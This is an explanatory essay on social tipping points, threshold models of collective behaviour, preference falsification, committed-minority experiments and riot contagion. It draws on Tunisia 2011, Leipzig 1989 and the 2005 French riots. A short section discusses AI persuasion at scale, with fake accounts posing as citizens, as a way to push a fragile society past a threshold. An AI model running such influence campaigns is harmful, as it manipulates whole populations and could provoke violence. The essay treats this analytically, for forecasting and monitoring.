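# Social tipping points, early warning signals and AI-driven destabilization of societies

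## What a tipping point is, and when a society can have one

A social tipping point is a threshold beyond which a small push sets off a large, self-sustaining change in a society. Researchers use the idea to explain why some societies look settled for decades and then change within weeks. Tunisia is a standard example. Zine El Abidine Ben Ali had been president for 23 years when, on 17 December 2010, a street vendor named Mohamed Bouazizi set himself on fire in Sidi Bouzid after a quarrel with local officials. Protests spread from there to the capital, the security forces failed to contain them, and on 14 January 2011 Ben Ali fled the country.

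Bouazizi's act cannot explain this by itself. In March 2010 another vendor, Abdesslem Trimech, had set himself on fire in the city of Monastir, and the government did not fall. The condition of the country must also have mattered, and complexity science, the study of systems with many interacting parts, has terms for describing that condition.

### A ball in a basin

A society can be pictured as a ball on hilly ground, where the ball's position represents the society's state, such as the share of people who openly defy the government. Each basin is a stable state. After a small push, the ball rolls back because stabilizing feedback works against the change. For example, arrests at a small protest frighten people, and the next week's protest is smaller. The rim of the basin is the threshold. Past it, the ground slopes toward a different basin, so a ball at the rim needs hardly any further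 push to cross over. Resilience is how far a disturbance can move the ball and still have it roll back, and a critical transition is the passage from one basin to the other.

Beyond the rim, self-reinforcing feedback does the work. A large crowd makes it safer for the next person to join, so the crowd grows without fresh provocation. Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, in *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, measure this with the loop gain g, the amount of further change that one unit of change produces on each trip round the feedback loop. Suppose 100 new protesters bring out g times as many newcomers the next day. With g = 0.8 the newcomers number 80, then 64, then 51, and the episode peters out at about 500 people in all. With g = 1.1 they number 110, then 121, and on the tenth day about 259, still rising. Change propels itself only when g is at least 1. (In a real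 country g would not stay fixed, if only because the supply of possible protesters runs out.)

A short equation makes the other terms exact. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions*, a review of tipping in the Earth system, use a model that comes down, without its random noise, to

dx/dt = −x³ + x + φ

where x is the state of the system and φ the outside pressure on it. For a society, read x = −1 as quiet, x = 1 as upheaval and φ as hardship. The units mean nothing; the shape is the point. With φ at 0, quiet and upheaval are both stable and the rim between them sits at x = 0, so a quiet society can take any push smaller than 1. Raise φ to 0.3 and the quiet state moves to −0.79 and the rim to −0.34, which leaves room for a push of only 0.45. At φ = 2√3/9, about 0.385, the quiet basin and its rim merge and vanish, and x runs up to about 1.15.

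If the hardship is then removed, so that φ returns to 0, the society stays in upheaval, at x = 1. The upheaval state disappears only when φ falls below −0.385, far below the level at which the upheaval began. This is hysteresis, where removing the cause of a transition does not by itself reverse it. Abrams and colleagues give unemployment as an economic example, since it can stay high after the recession that raised it has ended.

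No one has such an equation for a real country, and a real threshold would vary with other conditions. Abrams and colleagues give the example of the Amazon rainforest, which might survive the loss of half its trees under one combination of temperature, rainfall and fire, but collapse after losing a fifth under another. The bread price that a population will tolerate presumably depends similarly on wages, what people think of the government, and whether they expect soldiers to shoot.

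### Changes that only look like tipping

Rapid change on its own is weak evidence of a tipping point. If every thousand people who lose their jobs add the same number of protesters, protests will grow quickly in a sharp recession and shrink as the jobs return. The number of protesters stays proportional to the number of jobs lost throughout, so there is no threshold.

A burst of violence can also leave a society in the same state as before. On 27 June 2023 a police officer in Nanterre, outside Paris, shot and killed a 17-year-old, Nahel Merzouk, and riots broke out in cities across France. The riots were self-reinforcing for a few days, but they died down within about a week, and the same government, police and courts carried on.

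Merzouk's killing was a trigger, the particular event that gives a society a push. Triggers are easy to identify afterwards, which tempts people to treat them as the whole cause. Bouazizi and Trimech both set themselves on fire in Tunisia within the same year, but only Bouazizi's act was followed by a revolution. Tunisia may have been closer to a tipping point in December, when he acted, than in March, when Trimech did, or chance may have decided which story spread. We can't tell which from the triggers alone.

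### Three ways to tip, and which of them give warning

Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, sorted tipping into three kinds by cause and produced all three in one simple model of the Earth's climate. The same classification can be applied to societies, at least as a set of hypotheses.

*Bifurcation-induced tipping* happens when the stable state itself vanishes, as the quiet state does in the equation above at φ = 0.385. ("Bifurcation" is the mathematical term for this kind of qualitative change.) Sri Lanka's crisis in 2022 roughly fits this pattern. The government had run down the country's foreign reserves until it could no longer pay for enough fuel and medicine. Protests grew from March, and President Gotabaya Rajapaksa fled abroad in July. But we can't tell from these events whether the old order had stopped being stable before the protests began.

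*Noise-induced tipping* happens when a large random shock throws the ball over the rim of a basin that has kept its shape. A bank run is a clear social example. A sound bank has lent out most of its deposits and cannot repay everyone on the same day, so it has two stable states: one in which depositors leave their money alone, and one in which they all rush to withdraw it because the others are rushing. A false rumour can move the bank from the first state to the second even though nothing about its loans has changed. *Ruelle-Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (Chekroun and Lucarini, 2026) explains that the chance of such an escape depends on how stable the state is, and that the state need not be about to disappear.

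*Rate-induced tipping* occurs when conditions change too fast for the system to follow. *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems* (Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues, 2023) compares this to a ball in a basin that slides sideways. The ball rolls along inside if the basin slides slowly, but it can end up on the wrong side of the rim if the basin moves faster than some critical rate, even though the basin never became any shallower. The paper's examples are a predator and its prey, an ocean current and an electrical power grid. A possible social example is Kazakhstan, which lifted its price cap on the gas that many drivers use as fuel on 1 January 2022. The price roughly doubled, and within days protests turned into the deadliest unrest since the country's independence. The same rise spread over five years might have passed quietly, but that is uncertain, and Kazakhstan's government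 survived, so the example illustrates how speed could matter without being a proven instance of tipping.

Whether a transition can be seen coming depends on these differences. A basin that is about to vanish flattens first, so the ball takes longer and longer to roll back after each small disturbance. This critical slowing down can show up in data while the old state still holds. In *What Do You Mean, 'Tipping Point'?*, van Nes, Arani and colleagues (2016) point out that a shock to an unchanged basin gives no such warning. Abrams and colleagues extend this conclusion to rate-induced tipping, where the basin moves instead of flattening.

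Real cases would probably mix the three kinds of tipping. Chekroun and Lucarini work out how they combine in a simple system with one variable that is approaching a bifurcation. When the remaining distance to the threshold falls to a quarter, the system recovers half as fast, and the barrier that keeps a shock from tipping it shrinks to an eighth. A society in that position would most likely tip before it reached the threshold, after a fairly ordinary shock. An observer could then infer from slowing recovery that the danger was growing, but not when the society would tip.

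Ritchie and colleagues show that a system can briefly pass a critical level without tipping, if the pressure drops back before the system has had time to move. They add that reversing the pressure very quickly can itself cause rate-induced tipping, so the fastest way to relieve a strained system is not always the safest.

### Fragile is not the same as close to the edge

The term "tipping point" describes how a change happens, and the change may be welcome. After Ben Ali fled, Tunisia adopted a new constitution in 2014 and held competitive elections. Societal destabilization, by contrast, is a lasting loss of a society's ability to settle conflict peacefully, as in mass violence, government collapse or civil war. Libya and Syria, where uprisings began in early 2011, both suffered this. A country can also destabilize without a tipping point, if a foreign army invades or its institutions decay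 a little every year.

A fragile society is one whose institutions have little capacity or legitimacy to absorb shocks, so a given shock changes it more than it would a society with stronger institutions. A fragile society may still be far from a tipping point, or have no other stable state to tip into, though people easily confuse fragility with being near a threshold.

A poor or repressive society can be very stable and far from any tipping point. The North Korean regime survived a famine in the 1990s that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people, and when its ruler Kim Jong-il died in 2011, power passed to his son. Poverty and repression can sustain each other, since people who spend their days finding food have little time to organise, and informers make organising dangerous. Abrams and colleagues list repression and co-option (buying off possible opponents) among the things that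 lock a social system into its present state.

Fragility also does not predict outcomes well. Central authority was weak or contested across much of North Africa and the Middle East in 2011, but Libya, Syria and Yemen fell into civil war while Algeria, Jordan and Morocco did not. Some fragile societies are already in the worse basin, with a self-sustaining civil war, and the next threshold they cross might lead out of it. Calm does not prove that a society is safe either. Ben Ali ruled Tunisia for 23 years before an uprising removed him in 2011.

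### The complaint that the term explains too much

The earliest scientific use of "tipping point" that van Nes and colleagues found is in studies of American cities in the 1950s, where white residents left neighbourhoods rapidly once certain conditions held. For decades the term was confined to that subject. Its use grew rapidly after 2000, when the journalist Malcolm Gladwell published the bestseller *The Tipping Point* and climate scientists and ecologists adopted the term.

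Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, think the concept of a tipping point is now applied too broadly. They list tipping points that scholars have proposed for armed conflict, radicalization, polarization, electric cars and food waste, alongside the collapse of ocean currents, and doubt that a concept this broad yields much insight. Their stronger objection is that large social changes that look abrupt often have roots that go back decades, which an explanation based on a threshold and a final push leaves out. Such an explanation also makes the outcome seem inevitable once the push has come. They note that even for segregated neighbourhoods, researchers dispute on empirical grounds whether tipping describes what happened.

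One response is to define the term more strictly. Milkoreit, Hodbod and colleagues (2018), in *Defining tipping points for social-ecological systems scholarship*, reviewed 71 papers, found 23 distinct features in their definitions, and reduced these to four conditions: more than one stable state, abrupt change, feedback within the system that drives the change, and limited reversibility. Abrams and colleagues use three: self-reinforcing feedback, a threshold, and persistence. They prefer "persistence" to "irreversibility" because people can deliberately undo a social change, even one that would not reverse on its own. By their definition, the rapid spread of smartphones was not a tipping point, because it had feedback and lock-in but no sharp threshold.

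Van Nes and colleagues would apply the term more broadly, to any case where accelerating change, driven by positive feedback, carries a system to a new state. They argue that observers can often recognize runaway change but can seldom tell which mathematical scenario lies behind it. This definition is reasonable for describing change but less useful for warning of it, because whether a warning is possible depends on the scenario.

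A social change qualifies as a tipping point if an alternative state exists, the change sustains itself, and it is hard to reverse. Tunisia's 2011 revolution meets the last two tests reasonably well. On 13 January, Ben Ali promised cheaper food, an end to the shooting of protesters and his own retirement in 2014, but the protests continued and he fled the next day. It is less clear that Tunisia reached an alternative state. Competitive politics lasted about a decade, until President Kais Saied suspended parliament in July 2021, and that decade may have been either a second stable state or a slow return to the first. Milkoreit and colleagues see this as a general difficulty in social research, where it is often unclear whether specific stable states exist or how to find them. None of the social science papers in their collection applied the mathematics of bifurcations.

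Bentley, Maddison and colleagues (2014), in *Social tipping points and Earth systems dynamics*, doubt the basin picture. The sociologists who first wrote about tipping worked instead with individual thresholds, the share of others who must already have moved before a given person moves too. Bentley and colleagues also describe how the number of British banks grew by about 2.7% a year until 1810 and then shrank by about 1.2% a year for two centuries, though no observer at the time recorded anything that would have predicted the turn. The reversal was sudden, but it is unclear whether a two-century decline counts as a jump between stable states. The example may be better evidence of how loosely people apply the term than of how tipping works.

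### Two claims about AI and warning

Two current claims depend on these ideas. One is that AI persuasion at scale could push a fragile society past a threshold. AI systems can write to or converse with very large numbers of people at once, tailor the message to each, and run accounts that pose as ordinary citizens. For the claim to hold, this activity has to change what enough people believe, or what they think others believe. The society also has to be close enough to a threshold for that change to matter, and the resulting transition has to be destabilizing.

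The other claim is that nearness to a threshold can be detected early enough to help forecasting or monitoring. *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024) reviews the methods that such detection would use. The claim holds only if the approaching transition is of a kind that produces signs beforehand, someone is collecting data in which those signs appear, and the alarms are right often enough to be worth acting on.

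Whether early warning signals could detect AI-driven destabilization depends on the kind of tipping. Persuasion that eroded trust in elections or courts over several years would act like a slow rise in φ, and might show up as progressively slower recovery from disturbances, known as critical slowing down. A single fabricated story that set off a panic would act as a shock to an unchanged basin, so critical slowing down would not warn of it.

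## How one person or a small group can tip a crowd

A society passes a tipping point through feedback among individuals, each of whom looks at what others are doing and decides whether to join them. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) represents that decision with a number, the individual's threshold, which is how much of the group must join before that person does. At the threshold, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks. In a riot, the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows because the police can arrest only so many people, so a cautious person waits for a large crowd, while a reckless person will riot alone.

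### A hundred people in a square

In Granovetter's example, 100 people are milling about in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, which makes two, enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break the window, but nobody would be willing to be second, and the riot would end with one rioter.

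The average thresholds of the two crowds are 49.50 and 49.51, so an opinion survey could not distinguish them. Granovetter imagined newspapers reporting that radicals ran riot in the first case, and that solid citizens watched a lone troublemaker in the second. Both reports would be wrong about the people, because nearly identical crowds can behave in opposite ways. It is therefore risky to infer what people want from what a crowd did, or to predict what a crowd will do from what its members want on average.

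Let F(r) be the share of people whose threshold is r or lower. If a share r is rioting now, the share rioting at the next step is F(r), and the riot stops growing where F(r) = r. Granovetter applied this rule to a more realistic crowd whose thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25. When the thresholds cluster tightly around 25, about six people at most end up rioting. When their standard deviation passes roughly 12.2, the number jumps to nearly 100, which mathematicians call a bifurcation. The average is still 25, but the wider spread gives a few more people low thresholds, enough for the riot to grow until the many people near the average begin to join.

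Chance also decides who turns up. Suppose that thresholds in a city are spread evenly from 0% to 99%, with 1% of people at each, and that a random 100 people gather. Granovetter calculated a 37% chance that the crowd contains no instigator, and another 14% chance that it contains exactly one instigator and nobody willing to be second. So about half of such crowds would produce one rioter or none, even though they came from the same city and had the same grievances. The protests of the two Tunisian vendors in 2010 may have ended differently only because of who happened to be there.

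Two people could restart the stalled crowd. Both have threshold 2, so each needs two companions but sees only the instigator. If they agreed to step forward together, each would have the instigator and the other as companions, and the riot would grow to 100 people after all. A little trust between two people can therefore be enough to tip a crowd, which may be one reason why nervous governments infiltrate very small groups.

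Granovetter's model also assumes that people join exactly when turnout reaches their threshold, but real people are less consistent. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) adds a little randomness, so that someone whose threshold is ten points above the current turnout joins with a probability of about 12% instead of never. This made the outcome more predictable in simulated crowds of 100 at Granovetter's critical point, with an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. Without the randomness, almost everyone rioted in about a quarter of the crowds, and the riot failed in the rest. With it, every crowd reached full participation within 25 rounds, because sooner or later someone joined before turnout reached their threshold.

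That result weakens the lesson of the square for large, plainly discontented populations, where one missing link may only delay a riot. But crowds of ten stayed unpredictable. In crowds with little desire to act, where riots otherwise reliably failed, the same randomness sometimes produced an instigator and made the outcome harder to predict. The simulated people also get as many rounds as they need, while a real crowd may have an hour before the police clear the square.

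### People who hide what they want

Nobody can see another person's threshold, and under a harsh government people also hide their opinions. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) named this preference falsification, which means supporting in public what one dislikes in private. Each person in his model weighs the rewards and punishments attached to a public position against the discomfort of pretending. Siding with the opposition becomes more attractive as more people do so. A government that almost everyone hates can therefore have unanimous public support, which lasts because people see no dissent around them.

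In two of Kuran's numerical cases, everyone publicly supports the government before the shock. In the first, a bandwagon starts only if people come to expect that more than 50% will back the opposition, and it raises the opposition's support to 80%. In the second, the opposition has become better able to reward its supporters, so an expectation of just over 20% is enough, and everyone ends up switching. The second society is far nearer to a revolution, but an observer who counted only what people said in public would find no difference.

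In the model, a rise in private discontent can bring a revolution closer but cannot start one on its own. Something must also change what people expect each other to do, or what they stand to gain by switching sides. This would help explain why hardship predicts revolt poorly. Kuran cites research on France between 1830 and 1960 that found no correlation between collective violence and mass discontent.

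Hidden opposition also explains why revolutions surprise even the people who make them. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study judged his position very secure. In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the movement against him, told close associates that the Shah would manage to put the unrest down. The CIA and Khomeini both misjudged the Shah's position because Iranians were keeping their opposition to themselves. Once a regime has fallen, people speak freely about their grievances and historians can find many causes, so the revolution comes to look inevitable.

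East Germany in 1989 is the best-studied case. After the regime crushed a revolt by half a million people in June 1953, there were no mass demonstrations for 36 years. Then, on 4 September 1989, about 1,200 people gathered at St Nicholas Church in Leipzig, which held prayers for peace every Monday, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* (the SED was the ruling party). *October 2, 1989*, by the local museum Runde Ecke Leipzig, puts the march four weeks later at up to 20,000 people. A week after that there were 70,000, and the museum's *October 9, 1989* records that the city's police chief suggested a retreat because the crowd was so large. By 6 November the crowd was above 300,000, and the Berlin Wall fell three days later.

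In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, Lohmann (1994) studied 42 of these Monday demonstrations, which came in five waves between 1989 and 1991. She interprets them as a cascade of information. Because marching was dangerous, each march gave people at home evidence of how bad the regime was, which they could not get from newspapers or cautious neighbours. Once that was public knowledge, the regime could not last, and later demonstrations dwindled because there was less left to reveal. If she is right, a crowd's size matters mainly relative to what people expected, and a thousand ordinary citizens are stronger evidence than a thousand known dissidents, who would have marched anyway.

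Lohmann's later essay *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (1997) gives a small model of how much a revolt depends on expectations. Ten people live under a regime that falls if at least three of them revolt. Its fall is worth 1 to each of them, and revolting costs each some private amount between 0 and 1. A person revolts if that cost is below some cutoff, and the cutoff must be each person's best choice when everyone else uses it too. Three cutoffs meet this condition: 0, about 0.036 and about 0.28. At a cutoff of 0 nobody revolts, because nobody expects others to. At 0.28 the regime falls about 57% of the time, even though the people, their grievances and their risks are the same.

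Shifting a population from the first set of expectations to the last would not require convincing anyone that the regime was bad. *Regime change and revolutionary entrepreneurs* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) builds a theory of revolutionary violence on this point. In its model, a small vanguard attacks the government to change what ordinary people believe about how widespread anti-government feeling is. Someone might try to change the same belief with fewer resources by using many fake accounts.

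The Leipzig marches fit these theories well, but they would fit others too. Tens of thousands of East Germans left for the West through Hungary, Poland and Czechoslovakia that summer, and Mikhail Gorbachev's Soviet Union looked unlikely to send tanks as it had in 1953. Those changes would have lowered everyone's threshold at once, and the crowds would have grown in much the same way. Nobody measured people's thresholds beforehand. At the end of 1990, the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp and his co-authors surveyed 1,300 Leipzig residents about their motives, and most of the objections in Lohmann's essay are to that work. One is that the respondents already knew the revolution had succeeded, which must have affected their memory of how much they had thought their own participation mattered.

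### Who can see whom

Everyone in Granovetter's square sees everyone else, but in a country people mostly see their own friends, neighbours and colleagues. In 2002 the sociologist Duncan Watts published a network version of the threshold model, in which each person joins once a certain fraction of their own contacts has joined. If that fraction is 18%, someone with five contacts joins as soon as one of them does, since one in five is 20%. Someone with six contacts needs two, since one in six is under 17%.

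In Watts's model, a large cascade has to begin among people whom a single active contact is enough to activate, and these people must form a connected group that extends across the whole network. If ties form at random and everyone has the 18% threshold, this is possible only when people have on average between about one and six contacts. With fewer contacts, the network splits into separate pieces. With more, nearly everyone has so many inactive contacts that one active contact isn't enough to activate them. Close to the upper limit, most cascades die out at once, but occasionally one that starts in an apparently identical way reaches nearly everybody, and the person who starts it may have nothing special about them.

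Friendship also affects whether people join. Granovetter describes a person who will join a riot once half the crowd has, in a crowd of 100 where 48 are rioting. He would stay out if he counted everyone equally. If he counts each friend double, and 15 of his 20 friends are rioting, he perceives a turnout of 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. Friendship can also block a riot. When Granovetter and his co-workers simulated ties of this kind in the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, the whole crowd rarely rioted, and for most of the settings they tried the most common outcome was a single rioter.

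People usually need to hear a rumour from only one contact before repeating it, though Granovetter allowed that some want to hear it from two or three. A person may want to see several trusted people go first before joining an illegal march, so the shape of the network affects marches and rumours differently.

Suppose 10,000 people form a ring, each knows the two nearest people on either side, and each will join a protest only after two of their contacts have. If two neighbours start one, the next person along knows both of them and joins, then the next, until the protest has spread round the whole ring. If everyone instead has four contacts scattered at random among the 10,000, the chance that the two protesters share even one contact is about 1 in 600, so the protest almost certainly ends with them. A rumour, which needs only one contact to spread, moves slowly round the ring but soon reaches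 everyone in the scattered network, because the number of people newly hearing it roughly triples at each step.

The sociologist Damon Centola tested this in 2010 by placing 1,528 volunteers in online health communities. Joining a health forum spread to 54% of people in the tightly clustered networks and 38% in the randomly connected ones. Joining a forum carries no danger, and the gap would presumably be wider for a dangerous act. News of an uprising can therefore cross a country in an hour without making people elsewhere willing to copy it, which is one reason spread between places depends on more than communication.

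In Leipzig, people could get around this obstacle by going to the city centre on a Monday evening, where they could see how many others had come without needing several brave friends. Opp and his colleagues describe the Monday gathering as a focal point, an obvious time and place for people to meet without arranging it.

### How peer pressure creates a threshold

Thresholds describe individuals one by one. A simpler model uses only the average attitude, and in that form the strength of conformity decides whether a society has a tipping point at all. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, use a model of this family. Each person is either content (−1) or wants change (+1), and responds both to how serious the problems seem and to the attitude of everyone else. The standard equation is

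m = tanh(Km + H)

where m is the average attitude, K is the strength of peer pressure and H is the outside push toward change, such as hunger or a scandal. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and +1. It appears because people differ. When the total pull Km + H is 0 they split evenly, when it is 1 about 88% want change, and no finite pull persuades absolutely everyone. A value of m is a resting point if putting it into the right-hand side gives the same value back.

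With K = 1.5 and no outside push, society rests at m = −0.86, which means that about 7% of people want change. It could equally rest at +0.86, with 93% wanting change, and the boundary between the two states is an even split. If H rises slowly, dissent grows to about 21%. At H of about 0.21, the calm state disappears and dissent climbs to 96%. If the push then drops back to zero, dissent settles at 93%. Because of hysteresis, H would have to fall below −0.21 to restore calm.

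Peer pressure sets the size of each of these numbers:

| Peer pressure K | Dissent with no push | Push at which calm vanishes | Dissent just before | Dissent just after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2% | 0.53 | 15% | 99% |
| 1.5 | 7% | 0.21 | 21% | 96% |
| 1.1 | 25% | 0.02 | 35% | 79% |
| 1.0 or less | 50% | none | no jump | no jump |

The cut-off at K = 1 comes from the loop gain, which in this model equals K(1 − m²). In the calm society with K = 1.5, the gain is only 0.39, so disturbances die out. The gain reaches 1 where the calm state vanishes. If K is 1 or less, the gain cannot exceed 1, so attitudes follow the outside push smoothly, without a jump.

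A conformist society therefore looks calmest, withstands the strongest push, and changes most abruptly when it gives way. A society with K = 2 would jump when only 15% of its people wanted change, a level that a society with K = 1.1 exceeds on an ordinary day, so no single level of dissent signals danger in every country. The model is also crude because it assumes that average opinion influences everyone with the same force. Nobody knows how to measure K for a real population.

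The same equation can include a fraction of the population that wants change whatever others do, while the rest follow the rule above with no outside push. With K = 1.5, the calm state vanishes once this committed fraction reaches about 9%. The threshold is about 16% with K = 2 and about 25% with K = 3.1.

### Committed minorities in the laboratory

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested with real people whether such a critical mass exists. The researchers recruited 194 people online and randomly divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired people up, showed each pair a photograph of a face, and asked both partners to type a name for it. The researchers paid pairs whose names matched and penalized pairs whose names differed. People saw only their own choice, their partner's and their running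 pay, and did not know how large their group was. Every group soon settled on one name.

The researchers then introduced confederates who always used a new name. The groups formed five matched pairs, and in each pair the confederates made up less than 25% of one group and at least 25% of the other. All five smaller minorities failed, the largest of which was 21% of its group. On average, only 6% of the ordinary participants in those groups were using the new name at the end. All five larger minorities, which ranged from 25% to 31%, succeeded, and between 72% and 100% of the ordinary participants switched. In one pair, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

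*Tipping to Climate Action* (Wyse, Foxall and Tyson, 2025) builds on this work with a formula that shows how the jump happens. Each ordinary person remembers the last several names they heard and uses the most common one. Suppose people remember 12 names. If 15% of people push the new name, the chance that it is the most common in someone's memory is about 0.3%, and the few converts soon revert. If 25% push it, the chance is about 3.4%. Those converts raise the share of people using the new name to 27.6%, which creates more converts and raises it to 29%, then 30%, and the growth accelerates until nearly everyone has switched. With a 12-name memory, the tipping point is about 24%.

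The 25% figure depends on how much people remember. Centola and colleagues chose a memory length of about 12 names because it matched how their participants behaved. The same formula gives about 17% for a memory of five names and 39% for a memory of 100. They warn that 25% is not a universal value, though people often quote it as one. Changing an old custom, which people have met thousands of times, might take a much larger minority.

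Later experiments support the idea of a critical mass but suggest it is less dependable. In 2021 the economists James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler reported a game in which players' preferences drifted slowly toward a new option, while anyone who chose differently from the others paid a cost. A threshold model correctly predicted in 96% of cases whether a group would abandon the old norm. But many groups kept the norm long after it had begun to hurt them, even when players could set the cost of nonconformity themselves. Helping players reach a common understanding of the benefits of change led most groups to abandon it. This resembles Kuran's mechanism, except that the experimenters knew everyone's private preferences.

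Sönke Ehret, Sara Constantino and colleagues ran a similar coordination game around the 2020 US elections and published it in 2022. Some groups chose between neutral labels and others between partisan political images, with identical payoffs. After the researchers changed the incentives to favour a new norm, the neutral groups moved to it quickly. The partisan groups got stuck in costly disagreement. For anyone who wants to apply the 25% figure to politics this is a serious problem, because political choices nearly always carry an identity. (Experimenters have also found critical masses in groups of AI agents, which bears on how such agents behave more than on how people do.)

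### From a naming game to a revolt

Players in the naming game had no emotional attachment to the old name, and once enough of their partners used the new one, they earned more by switching. Centola and colleagues acknowledge that emotional commitment to established behaviour could add resistance. When they gave their simulated people a bias toward the old convention, the critical mass rose only slightly, but the partisan groups of 2020 suggest that real attachment can do more than raise the critical mass a little.

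The stakes also differ, since a participant who switched too early lost a small payment, while an East German who remembered 1953 had reason to fear being shot. High stakes raise thresholds and may also change the kind of decision people make. A participant can try a new name for one round and then go back to the old one, but a protester cannot undo being photographed by the police at an illegal march.

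A revolt also invites free riding. In the naming game, people who lagged behind lost money every round, but if a dictator falls, people who stayed at home enjoy the new government as much as those who marched. Even someone who is sure that the revolt will succeed therefore has a reason to let others take the risk. In Kuran's model, people ignore the political outcome when they choose a side, because their own effect on it is negligible, and respond only to reputation and conscience. A critical mass for revolt would have to be large enough that reputation and conscience alone would lead others to join, and the naming game doesn't show how large that is.

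Nobody tried to stop the confederates in the experiment by arresting them, bribing them or cutting off their internet connection, and they never got tired or lost heart, because the researchers had told them what to do. A real government tries to keep a committed minority small and out of sight, but it can accidentally help the minority grow, for example when a clumsy attack on a small protest brings out people who would have stayed at home.

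Leipzig gives a rough comparison. The city had a little over half a million inhabitants in 1989, so the 70,000 people on the streets on 9 October equalled about 13% of its population, though some had come from elsewhere. The police gave way well before a quarter of the city had marched. But joining a march is different from adopting a convention. Many more people than marched may have supported the marchers, and the authorities had to lose their nerve, which nobody in the naming game had to do. The experiments are good evidence that a determined minority can overturn what a majority does, and that the change can be sudden, but they don't show how many people it takes to bring down a government.

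## How protest and riots spread from place to place

In the autumn of 1989, people marched in the East German city of Leipzig, and in October crowds also gathered in Plauen, Dresden and East Berlin. Leipzig's example may have encouraged the other crowds. That would be protest diffusion, in which protest in one place leads people in another to protest. But people in all four cities lived under the same government and had seen neighbours leave for the West that summer. Common causes like these could have brought out all four crowds even if none of them had heard of the others.

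Diffusion and a common cause are hard to separate because they can produce the same pattern of protests. Suppose the price of fuel doubles in twenty towns on the same day, and families can live on their savings for one to three weeks. Protests will start in one town, then in several more, then tail off. This looks like an epidemic, though no town has influenced another. Neighbouring towns will tend to protest at about the same time because their people do similar work for similar wages. An organisation that calls a protest everywhere for the same Saturday also produces a cluster of protests.

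Braha (2023), in *Phase Transitions of Civil Unrest across Countries and Time*, found that a country's long-run level of unrest tends to resemble that of its neighbours, with concentrations in North Africa, the Middle East and South Asia. Braha notes that this could be "true contagion", where countries influence each other, or "apparent contagion", where neighbours share the same grievances. Better evidence for diffusion needs daily records of unrest in each place, and a comparison between places that had the same grievances but different ties to the first outbreak.

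### Riots as an epidemic

In 1978 Burbeck and colleagues used a standard model of infectious disease to describe riots. It divides people into those who might join (susceptible), those now rioting (active) and those who have stopped and will not return (exhausted). Rioters influence susceptible people to join, and they drop out at a steady rate because of arrest, fear or tiredness. The important quantity is the reproduction number, the average number of people each rioter draws in when almost everyone is still susceptible.

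The reproduction number works like the loop gain, and the cases can be towns as well as people. Suppose each town that riots sets off riots in 0.9 other towns, on average, before it calms down. A chain that starts in one town then reaches about 10 towns on average, however large the country is. If the number is 1.1 instead, the chain can keep growing until about 9% of towns have rioted. At that point each new riot sets off only one more on average, because some of the towns it would have reached have already rioted. The wave then shrinks, and it ends when about 18% of towns have rioted, or roughly 1,760 in a country of 10,000 towns.

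If each riot sets off riots in an average of 1.1 other towns, with random variation around that average, about 82% of chains that begin in a single town still die out early. One chain that dies out is therefore weak evidence that a country is below the threshold.

### France in 2005

On 27 October 2005 two teenagers, Zyed Benna and Bouna Traoré, died in an electricity substation in Clichy-sous-Bois, a poor suburb of Paris, while trying to escape a police patrol. Riots began there and spread across France for three weeks, even though the rioters mostly stayed in their own neighbourhoods.

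Bonnasse-Gahot, Berestycki and colleagues (2017), in *Epidemiological modeling of the 2005 French riots*, had unusually good data for studying this. They worked from daily police reports covering 853 municipalities over 44 days, which spared them the gaps and biases of newspaper reports. They counted each reported incident as one event, whether it was five burnt cars or stones thrown at firefighters. For a single town, their model is

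dλ/dt = −ωλ + βσλ

dσ/dt = −βσλ

where λ is the number of riot events per day, σ measures how many people could still join, ω is the rate at which rioters drop out and β is how readily people join them. A riot grows after a shock only if the reproduction number, βσ/ω at the start, is above 1. The fitted ω for the Paris area was 0.26 a day, so a typical rioter stayed active for about four days.

In this model, the chance of infection depends on the number of rioters, whereas in the usual model of a disease it depends on the share of people who are ill. The number matters because a crowd of a given size offers the same cover from the police in a large town as in a small one. A town with ten times as many susceptible people as another therefore has ten times the reproduction number, even if the two are equally poor. The model fitted far worse when the researchers replaced numbers with shares.

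In the model, people in each town respond to riots elsewhere, and nearer riots count for more. The model assumes that the number of susceptible people in each place is proportional to the number of young men aged 16 to 24 who had left school without a diploma. Only Clichy-sous-Bois receives an outside shock. The model reproduced a wave that moved around Paris and died out in the wealthier south-west using eight adjustable parameters, and the spread across the country using nine. The predicted and actual peak dates of the riots had a correlation of 0.80 among the 12 most active municipalities around Paris, and 0.77 among the more active of France's départements.

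The most important comparison for diffusion is with a version of the model in which distance makes no difference. Everyone in France could see the riots on television, so if television had spread them, this version should have done well. Instead, it predicted that the riots would peak everywhere on the same day, and it also got their sizes wrong. On a standard measure that weighs fit against the number of adjustable parameters, the model with distance scored better by 438 points, where a gap of 10 is usually decisive. A version in which riots spread only between adjacent towns also failed, because the real riots jumped over wealthy areas.

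The model also predicted noticeable rioting in Fleury-Mérogis, a town for which the researchers had no police data. They searched the press and found that a kindergarten had burnt there on 6 November. This is a small check, but it is independent of the data used to fit the model.

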